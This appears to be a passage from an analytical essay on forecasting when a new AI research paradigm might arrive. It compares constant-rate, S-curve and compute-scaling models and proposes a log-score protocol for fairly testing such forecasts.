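The wait for the next wave is more uncertain than the mean, because individual waits vary. If all orders of magnitude for the arrival rate are equally plausible beforehand, the chance that no new wave arrives within x years is

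(67 / (67 + x))²

This gives a 24% chance of a new wave within ten years and a median wait of 28 years. The central 95% range runs from about one year to 357 years. The calculation is mainly useful as a baseline that a more ambitious forecast should beat.

The two gaps between midpoints are weak evidence that the waves are regular, an assumption that would narrow the range. The gaps are 36 and 31 years, and adding their average to the last midpoint gives 2058. But two random waits would be at least this similar about 7% of the time. The fit is also biased toward well-spaced waves, because waves close together merge into one. The forecast changes with the series, too. Jin and colleagues' midpoints for academic systems are 1958.4, 1986.2 and 2017.6, an average gap of 29.6 years, which puts the next one in 2047.

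The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Far more people work on AI than in 1957, and their tools are better. If research now moves twice as fast and new paradigms arrive at a proportional rate, the mean wait falls from 34 years to 17. If each new paradigm is harder to find than the last, the wait could instead be longer. Two intervals are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

### Irregular steps and topics that come back

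In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that a technology's performance more often improves in irregular steps, separated by long periods without progress, than along a single S-curve, as was commonly believed. With Gareth James and Ji Zhu, they later turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step and Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* compares the model with Moore's law, Kryder's law (its equivalent for data storage), and the Bass and Gompertz curves, on 25 technologies in six markets. Step and Wait predicted performance better than the traditional curves, and neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law held across markets.

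These results support the idea that progress can resume after a plateau, so a fitted ceiling may mark only the end of one step. They give less support to adding S-curves of similar size at regular intervals. Step and Wait can use data from other technologies to predict the size of a step and the wait before it. No model can estimate either from a single series with two steps. It is unclear whether AI paradigms resemble steps in technologies such as displays or storage. Many of those steps are improvements within one technology, and a paradigm change is usually larger.

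Research topics can also revive. Publications on neural networks peaked in the 1990s, declined, and then rose much higher with deep learning. Among 200 fast-rising topics from abstracts published between 1975 and 2017, two-peak Gompertz curves fit 157 with less error than one-peak curves. But 157 is far too high a count of revivals, because the second peak adds three parameters, which nearly always reduces the error. The second peak clearly improved the fit for "internet" and "recurrent", but not convincingly for "big data".

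Even the clear cases are more useful for description than for forecasting. In 2000, a one-peak curve would have fitted the counts of neural network papers well, and nothing in those counts distinguished the topic from others that were fading for good. To estimate the chance of a revival, a forecaster would need to follow every topic that looked finished at a given date and count how many returned, because a sample of topics with two peaks leaves out all those that never revived.

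### Expecting new waves without relying on their dates

There is a reasonable economic argument for successive waves. When an established method stops improving quickly, researchers gain more by trying something else, and companies with large budgets have a strong incentive to fund the search. A new method may also have existed for years with little funding. Neural networks did, and they improved rapidly once researchers had enough data and computing power to train large ones. A forecaster who assumes that progress must stop when the current method slows ignores this shift to other methods.

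Moving effort to new methods does not guarantee that one of them will work, let alone by a certain date. After expert systems lost favor in the late 1980s, AI researchers had strong reasons to look for a replacement, yet deep learning took more than twenty years to become dominant. The wait may be shorter today, but a company or government that plans around a replacement in three years is assuming much more than that people will look for one. Lists of past waves also make successful replacement look more likely than it is, because they omit the fields in which the search failed.

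It is sensible for any long-range forecast to include some probability of a new wave, but estimating when that wave will arrive requires evidence other than a fitted curve.

### What evidence could inform the timing

The most useful outside evidence is a method that already works on a small scale. Ho and colleagues model capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is the gain from using more of it, and b reflects the quality of the method. A new method can start out worse than the old one and still overtake it if its k is higher. Suppose the old method has a k of 0.17 and the new one a k of 0.25, and the new one is 0.4 units behind at today's scale. It catches up when ln F has risen by 0.4/(0.25 − 0.17) = 5, which means about 150 times as much computing power. If developers increase computing power fourfold each year, this takes about 3.6 years.

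This calculation can date a wave before it affects the best scores, because it uses experiments on the new method itself. Its weakness is that it depends on the difference between two uncertain slopes. In Ho and colleagues' estimates, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Meta's Llama models, a spread as large as the difference in the example. Small-scale results also may not hold for large models.

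Data on inputs can help date a slowdown in the current wave. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (the range is 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 in total. On the 0.3 estimate, a halt in compute growth would cut progress by almost half. Chip supply shows no sign of such a halt. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to dprkay, a limit on reinforcement learning is closer, because it may already take up so much of the training budget that its share cannot double again.

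AI companies have the best early evidence. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the data Anthropic let it examine, including unreleased models' scores, training compute in each area and forecasts of a future model's results. Such data can show a new method's effects months before its release, but they cannot reveal a method that nobody has tried, and the public sees little of them.

### A fair test

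A fair test of whether a second curve can forecast a paradigm requires the forecaster to publish everything that could be adjusted later:

1. **The event.** State what will count as a new paradigm. For example, developers change how they build models in a way that they describe publicly, and within a year at least three of the new models, from at least two companies, score 5 points or more above the line for the older kind.
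2. **The data.** Archive the series and set a cut-off date. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results, and its figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro has moved from 154.0 to 153.1.
3. **The model.** Publish the equation, error model, priors and code, along with the rule for choosing the number of curves.
4. **The forecast.** Give the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates. A single predicted year is hard to score, and "soon" is impossible.
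5. **The rivals.** Publish at least one simple alternative, such as the constant arrival rate above. Use a straight line as the rival for forecasts of the index itself.
6. **The score.** Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each forecast gave to what actually happened. The higher total wins.

Suppose the fitted model gives a 50% chance of a new paradigm within three years and the constant-rate formula gives 8%. The model's log score will be ln(0.50/0.08), or about 1.8 points, higher than the formula's if one arrives, and about 0.6 lower if none does. A single success would still be weak evidence, because a forecaster with no skill could have guessed correctly. A convincing test needs dozens of technologies, including some that never had another wave. Researchers could run much of this test now on held-out historical data, provided they choose the technologies without looking at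 the outcomes.

None of the published fits to AI data considered here has passed such a test. Jin et al. and Ge et al. made their forecasts conditional on no breakthrough, so a new paradigm would not count against them. Modis came closer by giving a date, but he did not set a rule beforehand for what counted as a milestone. Epoch AI tested its curves on later data and chose its main forecast horizon in advance, but it ran the comparison in 2026, when reasoning models were already known.

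Ho and colleagues published a forecast of 4.4 units by October 2028, or about 192 points on the public index. The forecast extends a straight line and predicts no new paradigm. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 was about seven points above that line.
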